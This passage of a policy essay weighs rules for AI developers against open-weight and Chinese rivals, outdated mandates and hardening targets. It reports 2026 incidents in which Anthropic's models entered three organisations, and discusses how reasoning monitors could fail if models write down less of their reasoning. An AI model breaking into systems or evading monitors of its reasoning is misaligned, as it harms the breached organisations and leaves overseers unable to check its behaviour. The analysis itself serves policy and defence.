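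He has a point about the incidents of 2026. But restraints on closed models may keep a new hacking ability from criminals for only four to seven months, which is how long open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

Rules that apply before publication can work for open weights, because the developer still has the only copy. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train leading open-weight models, and they could host embedded evaluators until the weights were published, though the main difficulty would be getting China to require this. AI Central thinks that open-weight developers couldn't host evaluators because they have no central organisation, but that may be true only of some volunteer projects.

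### Rivals abroad

Trump's main objection to binding rules is that they would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the best Chinese models have historically lagged American ones by around six months to a year, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. A three-month pause by American companies alone would cut their lead by a quarter to a half, and a year-long pause could eliminate it. If Chinese developers were less careful, the most capable models might end up being more dangerous.

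This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, and probably a decisive one if there is no plan for what happens when that country's lead runs out. It is much weaker against monitoring and reporting, since even OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't seem to have set the company back much. Some restraints would also help preserve the American lead. Wiblin thinks China's government may well be able to steal model weights from American companies, which would let it copy their models without having to build its own. A law requiring better security would make that harder.

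### Rules that become outdated

A law written in 2027 may require a method that no longer works in 2029. For example, OpenAI's monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. Wiblin mentions OpenAI's work on looped transformers, which process information repeatedly through the same layers before producing text. OpenAI reports that this design didn't reduce its ability to monitor models by much, but Wiblin wants Congress to see the experiments. If later models write down less of their reasoning, a law that required companies to read it would give false reassurance.

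Legislators can reduce the risk that rules become outdated by specifying the result a developer must achieve and leaving the method open. For example, a law could require a developer to detect unauthorised access within an hour and to prove in regular drills that it can. A law could also require regular revisions. The Kill Switch Act would make officials update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year. These steps would help keep monitoring and reporting rules current, because such rules are easy to change. A ban based on today's tests of superintelligence would be harder to correct, because companies and politicians would fight over every change to the definition.

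### Strengthening the targets

Governments could make the systems that AI models attack harder to break into, instead of restraining the models. Rescorla, writing for policymakers, considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI and recommends managing the consequences. He also advises anyone who runs an AI agent to assume that it will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, an agent that arranges meetings shouldn't have access to the payroll system.

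Better defences work whatever model an attacker uses. Suppose 60% of the damage from AI-driven attacks comes from open-weight or foreign models that American law can't control. Perfect restraint of American closed models would then prevent only 40% of the damage. Software repairs that halved the success rate of every attack would prevent 50%, and doing both would prevent 70%.

The 2026 incidents partly support this approach. Ordinary security might well have kept Anthropic's models out of the three organisations they entered in the incidents disclosed in July. Hugging Face would have been harder to protect this way, because the attackers also used previously unknown flaws.

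Several proposals in Congress would help defenders. Crowell & Moring describes plans for government and business to work together on using AI to find and repair security flaws, and for local governments to receive training and resources to protect essential services. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican representative from New York, wants defenders to have advanced AI tools to fix flaws before attackers find them. Such spending faces less opposition than restrictions on developers because it doesn't slow AI down and it creates business for technology companies.

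Many organisations are slow to fix security flaws. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. When attackers use a badly protected system to reach others, its owner often bears only part of the damage. Governments may therefore have to impose duties on software makers and operators of essential services, which would revive many of the arguments about cost and enforcement. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to provide security updates for many digital products, but its main duties aren't due to apply until December 2027.

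Software repairs can't protect people from a new disease, so the case for restraining AI models is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, provided the restraints apply before anyone publishes the models' weights. The nearest equivalent to a software repair is to make the materials for a biological weapon harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.
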